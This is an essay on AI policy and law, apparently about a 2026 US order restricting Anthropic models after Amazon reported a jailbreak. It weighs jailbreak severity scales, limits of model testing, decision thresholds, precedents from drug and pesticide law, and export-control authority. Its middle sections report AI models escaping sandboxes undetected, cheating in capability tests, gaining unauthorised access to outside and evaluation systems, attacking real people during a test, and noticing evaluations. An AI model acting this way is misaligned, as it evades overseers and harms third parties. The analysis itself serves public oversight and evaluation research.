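| Capability gain | Zero: eight other models wrote the same exploit | At or near the top | Top: exposes the abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Low: several flaws, one exploit | High | Top: works across many attack tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate: exploit code in one case only | Probably high | High: one prompt that anyone can copy |
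| Discoverability | Uncertain | Uncertain | Top: already public |
| Resulting level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 | CJS-4 |

Discoverability is uncertain on either set of facts. Amazon did not publish the technique, which points to a low score. But five other companies had reportedly found it too, and Anthropic's leaders argued on 12 June, as reassurance, that the jailbreak was simple. On the scale Anthropic published three weeks later, simplicity makes a jailbreak worse unless it adds no capability.

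The universal jailbreak in the table resembles an example that Anthropic published with the scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes that example as a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which Anthropic rates CJS-4. Anthropic rates a harmless example from common programming tutorials CJS-0. A universal jailbreak of a weak model could also rate CJS-0, because attackers might already have better tools than anything the jailbreak unlocked.

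Capability gain also depends on when the jailbreak happens. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could have given attackers the same help. The same jailbreak would not be severe today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and the model would give attackers nothing new.

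Added capability is a sensible measure of what one jailbreak contributes on a given day, but it works less well as a measure of danger over time. Each new release raises the baseline for the next, so every developer could truthfully say that its own model adds little. Officials who look only at added capability might therefore never find reason to stop a release, even as the tools available to attackers steadily improve.

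### The case for acting on a narrow flaw

Officials could have accepted Anthropic's replication in full and still had good reason to worry. The CJS scale rates a jailbreak that someone has reported, but a government also has to consider those that nobody has reported yet. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within about two days of the launch, although testers had spent thousands of hours on them beforehand. The safeguards may therefore have had other gaps, and Anthropic itself ranks the model first at exploiting software flaws. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

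How much one flaw reveals about others depends partly on who else has found it. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The same method works for flaws. If two teams each find ten, and five appear on both lists, the total is probably about 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5). If only one appears on both lists, the total is nearer 100. Lawrence reported that five other companies had found the same workaround as Amazon. If they found it independently, this suggests that there were few easy flaws, although attackers could probably have found this one. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it is little help with a universal jailbreak that might take an expert months to find.

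Officials also had reason to distrust Anthropic's word. The company was losing access to customers for its newest products and had just filed to go public. It chose the models for the comparison and ran the tests. It then drafted a scale on which its account of the finding scores zero.

Even an honest company can miss things in its own records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It found a fourth in August, but only because it was gathering transcripts for METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review, and came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company's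 August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed both lapses itself, so they are evidence of candour as well as of weak detection.

The government may also be unable to publish some of its evidence. If an intercepted message showed that a foreign intelligence service was probing Fable 5, even a minor jailbreak would look more serious, because a capable attacker was searching for others. Publishing the message would warn that service to change its methods. Albergotti's report of suspected Chinese access to Mythos shows that such probing is a realistic possibility. But an official with no secret evidence can just as easily claim to have some, so someone with security clearance has to check.

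Amazon's mixed interests make its warning harder to weigh. It invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells Claude to cloud customers, so it had little reason to exaggerate. That makes its report more credible than a similar one from a rival. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and it could have been blamed if an attacker had used a flaw it knew about and had not reported. Jassy's remark that all companies' frontier models were a worry supports the government's general concern, but it also supports Anthropic's argument that Fable 5 was not a special case.

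The fear of wider flaws was reasonable on 12 June, when nobody had had time to look for them. It could be tested by trying variations of the technique on harder targets. Government specialists then examined the safeguards for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. In hindsight, this weakens the case for the order. Whether the fear justified the order on 12 June depends on how probable a danger must be before a state may act.

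### Why tests miss things

The Amazon dispute concerned one technique and could be settled with fairly simple evidence. Judging a whole model is much harder, partly because outsiders cannot easily test the abilities that its safeguards block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several independent organisations tried to test Fable 5 before the suspension but could not do so fully, because the model refused some prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, it fell back to Opus 4.8 100% of the time. These tests measure what an ordinary user gets, but a successful jailbreaker would get more. To measure the difference, testers need a version with fewer safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

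Outside evaluators therefore depend on the company they are evaluating. In its summary of a September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests itself, with ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

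METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much such an arrangement can establish. The report covered misalignment, the risk that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Misuse by an attacker is a different danger, but assessing either one depends on tests. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

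That last doubt is the most serious, because a test that might miss a danger provides little reassurance when it finds none. And a conclusion that relies on a model's limited capability becomes weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. The criticism they published suggests that they wrote freely. But a veto makes published reviews a less reliable sample, because the public may never learn about a review that a company blocks.

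METR later got much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Even those who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

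Tests can also go wrong because a model may notice that it is being tested and act differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that the problem may be more common than the company believes and that models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

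The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has since measured how often this suspicion arises. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure covers one model in one test, and a model that considers the possibility may not act on it. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary use, because a model that raises the question everywhere has not recognised the test. Still, evaluators can no longer assume that a model will behave as well for users as it does in a test.

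Evaluation awareness matters less in jailbreak tests. These tests are meant to measure how much dangerous help a determined attacker could get, and evaluation awareness affects the result only if it makes the model perform below its ability or refuse more often.

Monitoring after release could make up for some of what tests miss, but it is becoming less reliable too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind UK AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. One experiment tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape the weakest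 sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The researchers had also switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor could see its actions but not its written reasoning.

Test scores can also overstate what a model can do, because a model may cheat and earn a score that its skill at the intended task does not justify. UK AISI has found models cheating in its capability tests, and it treats its count of cases as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some. One attempt to cheat also revealed a different danger. In a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems.

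Bad behaviour in a test is therefore usually stronger evidence than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a UK AISI test. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model appears to believe nothing in the test is real.

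## How much evidence should a state need before it restricts a model?

Testing rarely settles how dangerous a model is, so officials usually have to decide while still unsure. They may restrict a model that would have done little harm, which costs its users money and takes a tool away from defenders. They may also leave a dangerous model unrestricted and allow an attack that a restriction would have stopped. If officials demand more evidence, they will impose fewer needless restrictions but allow more attacks. No standard of proof avoids both mistakes, but a simple calculation shows roughly how much evidence to require.

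### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a model will contribute to some serious harm if it stays available, and let L be the loss if that happens. A restriction prevents only a share r of the loss, because attackers have other tools, and it has a cost C of its own. On average it saves p × r × L. It is worth imposing when that saving is larger than C, which is the case when

p > C / (rL)

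As an invented example, suppose that suspending a model for a year would cost its users $200 million, that an attack would do $20 billion of damage, and that the suspension would prevent a quarter of that damage. The preventable loss is $5 billion, and $200 million is 4% of that. Officials should therefore suspend the model if they put the chance of the attack above 4%.

That is far below the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil lawsuit. Officials who follow the rule will look wrong most of the time. If they suspend 25 models that each carry a 4% risk, they should expect that only one would have led to an attack. The rule still makes sense because that one attack would have done so much damage.

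Now suppose that rival models offer attackers almost the same help, so the suspension prevents only 1% of the damage. The preventable loss falls to $200 million, which is what the suspension costs, and the threshold rises to 100%. Even if officials were certain an attack was coming, they would gain nothing by suspending this one model.

This helps explain why the two sides didn't address each other's arguments in June. Anthropic's finding that other models could reproduce Amazon's results concerned r, while officials mostly talked about how bad an attack could be. If Anthropic was right, those flaws could not have justified the order, however worried officials were about them. Officials would have needed to point to a different danger, such as an undiscovered jailbreak that would expose abilities no rival model had. The value of r would be much higher for that danger, but the danger's probability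 was harder to estimate.

A low threshold lets officials act on a small risk, but they still owe everyone good evidence that the risk is that large. For example, a forecaster with fifty years of river records can show that a town has a 4% chance of flooding this spring. A neighbour who says "maybe 4%" gives the same number but no evidence for it.

### What the formula leaves out

Frontier models are too new and too different from one another for anyone to estimate p from past cases. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have the history of millions of houses. If officials in June had put the chance of serious harm at 10% and Anthropic had put it at 0.5%, they could have agreed on a threshold of 4% and still disagreed about whether to restrict the model. The formula is most useful when every reasonable estimate of p falls on the same side of the threshold.

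The possible losses also vary in size. Suppose a model carries a 3% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion loss. The rare disaster accounts for $500 million of expected loss, and the smaller, more likely loss accounts for $30 million. The decision therefore depends mostly on the rare disaster, which people have the least evidence about.

A suspension can make attacks easier, because defenders who lose a model repair fewer flaws. If the unrepaired flaws allow as much damage as the suspension prevents, r is zero. The formula also adds up costs without regard to who bears them, and some fall on foreigners. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many close US allies were already relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems when the order cut them off. In the invented example, if half of the $200 million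 falls on foreigners and officials count only their own citizens' losses, their threshold drops from 4% to 2%.

Officials also face uneven blame for restricting a model and for leaving it open. Journalists and legislators can trace an attack to the decision to leave the model open, but probably nobody will ever connect a suspension to the hospital software that went unrepaired because of it. An official who fears blame for a missed attack four times as much as blame for an equally harmful restriction will act at a probability of 1% instead of 4%. The bias can also favor leaving a model open, because users of a popular product complain on the day it disappears, while the attack that officials feared may never come.

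### Short pauses and long suspensions

So far the calculation has treated the decision as final, but officials can act, learn more and change course. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this matters, using the example of a plan to develop a natural area. Development destroys the area for good, while waiting keeps both options open. If people may soon learn more about what the area is worth, the benefits of development should have to do more than exceed its costs on average, because developing now gives up the chance to use that knowledge.

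How this applies to AI depends on which step is hard to undo. Delaying an open-weight release preserves the choice of whether to release, as Arrow and Fisher described, because nobody can recall the weights once they are out. A developer can switch off a hosted model later, but the harm from any attack in the meantime would be permanent. A suspension can also do lasting damage if customers move to another supplier or an ally decides to stop relying on American models.

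In the invented example, suppose a two-week pause would cost $10 million. Suppose also that $1 billion of the $5 billion in preventable loss would fall within those two weeks, because attackers would hurry to use a newly found jailbreak before the developer repaired it. The threshold for the pause is then $10 million divided by $1 billion, or 1%. An official who puts the risk at 2% should pause the model while people test it, but should not suspend it for a year.

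Shortening a pause does not by itself reduce the proof it needs. If the same loss were spread evenly over the year, a two-week pause would prevent only about $190 million, and the threshold would be about 5%. The case for acting on weak evidence is strongest just after someone finds a flaw, when attackers have the most to gain and testers have had no time to look. It weakens with each week that testers search and find nothing worse.

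The lower standard for a short pause also depends on the pause ending. Lutnick's letter set no end date, so no customer could have known on 12 June that the order would last eighteen days. Officials who want to rely on the lower standard should have to set an expiry date and name the tests they will run before then. Otherwise they can keep extending a short suspension without ever meeting the standard for a long one.

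### The precautionary principle

Environmental and health regulators often deal with uncertainty by appealing to the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Janssen and van Asselt, who study how European courts apply the principle, point out that it has no single accepted definition.

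The Rio version only removes one excuse for doing nothing, and the words "cost-effective" leave room for a calculation like the one above. A stronger version requires regulators to forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version forbids everything, including inaction, because every option carries risks. A regulator who applied it to Mythos 5 would have to keep the model from the public because attackers might use it, but also keep it available because defenders without it might miss a flaw that lets an attacker into a water system. Sunstein thinks people find the stronger version helpful only because they overlook some of the risks.

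Sunstein does defend a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability, he thinks regulators may reasonably give it extra weight, as long as they also consider what the precaution costs and what new risks it creates.

Some companies already behave roughly this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Although the companies had not shown that the danger was real, they acted because the possible harm was enormous and extra safeguards were much less burdensome than withholding the models.

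The narrower principle fits the June order less well. Amazon's finding concerned software flaws, and nobody has publicly described a likely path from those flaws to a catastrophe. A path is easy to imagine, but if imagining one were enough, officials could suspend any capable model. To rely on the principle, they should have at least some evidence linking this model to a catastrophe, even if they cannot say how probable the catastrophe is.

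### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

AI policy researchers have had a similar argument. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that year and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted to leave existing rules alone until people understood the marginal risk of AI, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

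Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect and answer these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence but think the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Harms that are hard to measure receive less study, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect warnings before it exploded on its tenth. Tobacco companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation.

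Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because making companies test and report is a way to get the missing evidence.

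They list fifteen such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI.

This distinction removes much of the disagreement. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the high standard for policies that commit a government to a lot, and a requirement to report incidents commits it to very little. Bommasani and other supporters of evidence-based policy have since called for many of the same measures, including more testing before release, more public disclosure and legal protection for outsiders who break safeguards in good faith. They also favour agreeing in advance which evidence should trigger which response, so that people who disagree about how soon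 a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

Critics fear that process rules will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information these rules produce persuaded lawmakers, which is how democratic policy should work. That is a good answer for registration and incident reports, but it is less convincing for compulsory risk assessments. An official who can keep calling an assessment incomplete can delay a release indefinitely, and the process rule then works as a substantive one.

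The June order was about as substantive as a measure can be, so Casper and colleagues' argument does not support it. Their argument does suggest how the government might have avoided such a hurried decision. If the law had required developers to report flaws and submit to independent assessments, officials would have had more evidence than warnings from Amazon and other companies and any tests the government had managed to run.

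Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable, so waiting won't necessarily bring better evidence. Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping options open depends on people learning something in the meantime, so a government that waits without requiring anyone to gather information gains little from the delay. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, accordingly urges policymakers to set up systems through which frontier developers report information about risks.

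### What the law requires for drugs, pesticides and animal feed

Regulators in other fields have long had to act before the evidence was complete. Under the main US drug statute, *P.L. 75–717* (1938) as later amended, the health secretary may suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". Under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (1977), a hazard can count as imminent before the final injury has happened, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must consider how many injuries to expect and how severe and lasting they would be.

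The secretary first used this power in 1977, against a diabetes pill called phenformin, which could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. The ordinary procedure for withdrawing a drug could take six to twelve months, and the FDA estimated that between 10 and 700 people might die in that time. Doctors and patients sued to keep the pill on sale. In *Forsham v. Califano*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. Corcoran accepted that respectable scientists disagreed but held that their disagreement did not make the decision arbitrary. The judge also held that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could finish, even if there is no crisis.

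The estimate of deaths was very imprecise, ranging from 10 to 700, but even the lowest figure was serious. The secretary also limited the harm the decision would do if it was wrong. Sales continued for 90 days so that patients could change treatment, and the few for whom the benefits outweighed the risks could still get the pill afterwards. Before the decision, the FDA had held a public hearing at which the manufacturers spoke.

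The plaintiffs argued that other drugs might be just as dangerous, but Corcoran was not persuaded. Anthropic made a similar argument about other models, and it is stronger for AI than for drugs. Taking phenformin off the market prevents deaths from phenformin even if other dangerous drugs remain on sale, but attackers who lose access to one of several equivalent hacking tools can use another. In the formula, r was high for phenformin and may have been close to zero for the flaws Amazon found.

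US pesticide law gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a similar emergency power. In August 2024 the agency used it to suspend DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. EPA (2024) described this as its first such action in almost 40 years. According to the suspension order (Federal Register, 2024), to suspend a pesticide while it decides whether to cancel its registration, EPA must find that serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two that cancellation takes. To suspend it before holding a hearing, EPA must expect such harm within the few months that the hearing would take. Courts have told the agency to weigh the seriousness, immediacy and probability of the harm against the product's benefits, and to consider how much information it has.

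EPA relied mainly on a study in rats. A daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed thyroid hormones in rat fetuses, although ten times as much had no such effect on their mothers. The agency estimated that some workers were exposed to as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In children, such a disturbance could cause lifelong brain damage. Nobody was likely to trace a child's problems to a weedkiller, so if EPA had waited for proven injuries, it might never have acted.

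EPA spent years seeking evidence before it issued the emergency order. It demanded the rat study in 2013, and the manufacturer delivered it in 2022. By the time of the order, the manufacturer had stopped selling the weedkiller and had offered to limit its use. EPA decided this was not enough because growers still had supplies and the agency could not enforce a voluntary promise. The order would lapse unless EPA began formal cancellation within 90 days.

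European law addresses more directly how speculative a danger may be. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Denmark had raised the alarm about one of the four, virginiamycin, but the EU's own expert committee had found no immediate risk to public health there. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban and lost.

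*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains the rule the court set in *Pfizer v Council*. Officials do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but they may not adopt a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Before acting, they must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. Experts advise on the facts, while political institutions decide how much risk society should accept. If the institutions reject the experts' opinion, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

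On the same day, the Court of First Instance also decided *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion case about another of the four antibiotics. The judgment describes the acceptable level of risk as a "critical probability threshold", which is close to the idea behind the formula. Officials may set this threshold considering how severe and how reversible the harm would be, and they may act at very short notice if they must. They may not demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product will never do harm. The reported demand in June for safeguards that nobody could bypass would have faced the same objection.

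None of these laws governed the June order, but they offer a useful comparison. The risk would probably not count as purely hypothetical under the Pfizer rule, since Amazon had shown that a safeguard could fail. The rule also requires a thorough assessment, which is a bigger problem for the order because the public does not know when officials carried out the evaluation Kessler mentioned or what it found. The EU court also judges a measure on the information that was or should have been available when officials adopted it. On that approach, Anthropic could not use the failure to find a universal jailbreak by 30 June to show that the order had been wrong, and the government could not justify the order with tests it ran after 12 June.

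Unlike the hazards of a drug or pesticide, attackers adapt to safeguards. EPA could spend eleven years on DCPA, but even eleven weeks might be too long to respond to a serious jailbreak. Some of the evidence about attackers will also be secret. These differences justify a faster decision and a less complete assessment, but they do not explain why officials could not say what kind of harm they expected, how they thought the model would contribute to it, and why other models did not pose the same risk.

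### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence does not show whether a risk is above or below the threshold, the side that bears the burden of proof loses. That burden is separate from the duty to produce evidence, which can sensibly fall on whoever has the evidence.

Under US pesticide law, a product's maker must continue to bear the burden of showing that it meets the legal standard, even after years on the market. That rule suits a product that nobody may sell without a licence. But a developer in the United States needs no general licence to release an AI model, so a government that wants to stop a release would ordinarily have to justify doing so.

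A state still has good reasons to ask more of the developer before release. The developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them. No customers depend on the product yet, so a short delay does relatively little harm. Amodei accepted part of this in a blog post two days before the June order, which Just Security quotes. He called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research.

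A state can reasonably require a developer to show that competent testers with enough access looked for specified dangers and that the results stayed within limits set in advance. It should not require proof that the model is safe, because no amount of testing could provide that. If the developer meets that requirement, an official who still wants a delay should have to identify what the tests missed.

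The burden of proof should move to the state after a model is released, because people have begun to rely on the model and a suspension would take it away from them. Officials should have to point to new evidence, such as a jailbreak or an attack, and explain why it puts the risk above the threshold. The company should still have to hand over usage logs and give testers access quickly, because the state cannot make its case without them. If the company refuses, officials can fairly assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable to it.

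The burden of proof should shift to the government only if the company gave government testers a proper chance to examine the model before release. If it shifted automatically on release, companies would have a reason to release before testers had finished. Whether Anthropic gave testers that chance is in dispute. If it did, the government had to show what Amazon's report added to what its own testers already knew; otherwise, Anthropic had a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

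The state should also need more evidence the longer a restriction lasts. A credible report of a serious jailbreak may be enough to justify a pause of a few days, even if nobody has yet checked how far the problem extends. To renew the pause, officials should have to present the results of their own tests and compare the model with its rivals. For an open-weight model, nearly all the proof has to come before release. If the model would add much to what attackers can already do, its developer should have to produce more proof than the developer of a hosted model.

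## Did US export control law allow the June order?

US export control law probably did not allow the June order as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it. The law gives the Commerce Department wide power over technology and might have supported a narrower order. But Lutnick's order covered every foreigner's use of a hosted model, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had long told companies that using software over the internet is not an export. Lutnick also relied on a statute that calls for a public process before the department controls a new technology, and nobody has shown that this process took place.

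### How a licence requirement arises

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the Act gives the president broad authority and, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a licence only if it is about to export a covered item and a rule requires a licence for that export.

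An item can be a physical product, software or technology. The statute defines "technology" as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item (quoted in Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A blueprint for a jet engine is technology because an engineer needs it to build the engine.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* regulation defines an export first as an "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States. Under the regulation, a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read). Releasing object code (the version that a computer runs) is not a deemed export.

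Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* provision, technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when a foreign person receives it in a spoken or written exchange. An engineer in Boston who shows the jet-engine blueprint to a French colleague has therefore exported it to France under the law. If the colleague only glances at the finished engine, the engineer has probably released nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* guidance exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, so a French student on a visa counts as a foreign person but a French green-card holder does not.

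Even an export needs a licence only if a rule requires one. Many of the rules appear in the Commerce Control List, which assigns items to numbered categories. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule gave model weights their own category in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it has not enforced. Lutnick therefore had no working list entry for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

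Other rules depend on who will use an item and for what. They can apply to items that are not on any control list, but usually only if the exporter knows about the forbidden use. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter to notify it of a risk in certain exports. The company then needs a licence for those exports, regardless of what it knew before.

### From chip sales to a worldwide order

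BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters named particular customers that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and they often came before a broader public rule. The law firm HSF Kramer adds that Nvidia received letters in 2025 about selling some of its products to China.

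The chip letters raised few doubts about what the export was, because a company was shipping a physical product and BIS was concerned about its destination. The June order restricted access to a model that stayed where it was, and the restricted customers included every foreign person in the world.

Because of this history, Just Security first guessed that Lutnick had relied on the power over weapons of mass destruction. Reporters soon obtained copies of the letter, which showed otherwise. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds. One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which deals with foreign military intelligence. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the power over emerging technologies.

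### The military-intelligence rule

BIS created this control in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Its current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

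The rule defines its targets narrowly. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use means developing, running or repairing items on US lists of military equipment to support such an organisation. Searching a hospital's software for flaws would not obviously qualify. But BIS can also act on the risk that an item will reach such an organisation, which was the government's easier argument. The rule does not cover criminal gangs, and a different rule covers civilian spy agencies, although both might want to use a jailbreak.

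Lutnick's finding about risk had some support. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave it a factual basis in the public record. A foreign military hacker would want such a tool, and Amazon had just shown that a safeguard could fail.

The order's scope is much harder to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick cited a rule about a defined set of countries but restricted foreign persons from all countries, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Under the law, letting the French student in Boston use Fable 5 is at most an export to France, which is not on the list. To apply the rule to the student, officials would have to argue that access might pass from France to, for example, Russia's GRU.

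Officials could reply that diversion works this way. A Russian officer could open an account through a front company in Dubai, and Anthropic had no reliable way to find out. If any foreign account might be a front, only a worldwide requirement would work. The argument is serious for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for. But it would also let BIS require a licence for every laptop sold abroad, and the words "specific exports" would then mean very little.

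The argument is weaker still for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had admitted the model's customers to Project Glasswing itself and knew who they were. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, so officials could evidently tell some foreign users from others.

Applying for a licence would not have helped much. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick explained in the letter how Anthropic could apply, but BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption is sensible for a sale to Russian military intelligence, but it would have amounted almost to a ban for a British hospital that wanted to check its own software.

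### What was the government controlling?

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein's analysis suggests three possible exports: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can produce, and any use of the running model.

Export control law applies most clearly to a model's weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving a foreign person access to them is probably a release. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

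Lutnick did not limit the order to the weights. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. This raises a problem because the regulations define technology as information needed to make or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The definition does include the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI.

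The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, and according to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. It seems to fit Fable 5 poorly, since millions of people could use the model but nobody outside the company could obtain a copy. It fits open-weight models much better, so the law is least useful against the models that are easiest to copy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public.

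The government could make a simpler argument based on **dangerous outputs**. If a user in Moscow asks the model for working attack code and gets it, the code may be information that the user needs to develop or use a controlled cyber tool. The release would then be clear, because the user can see the information on the screen.

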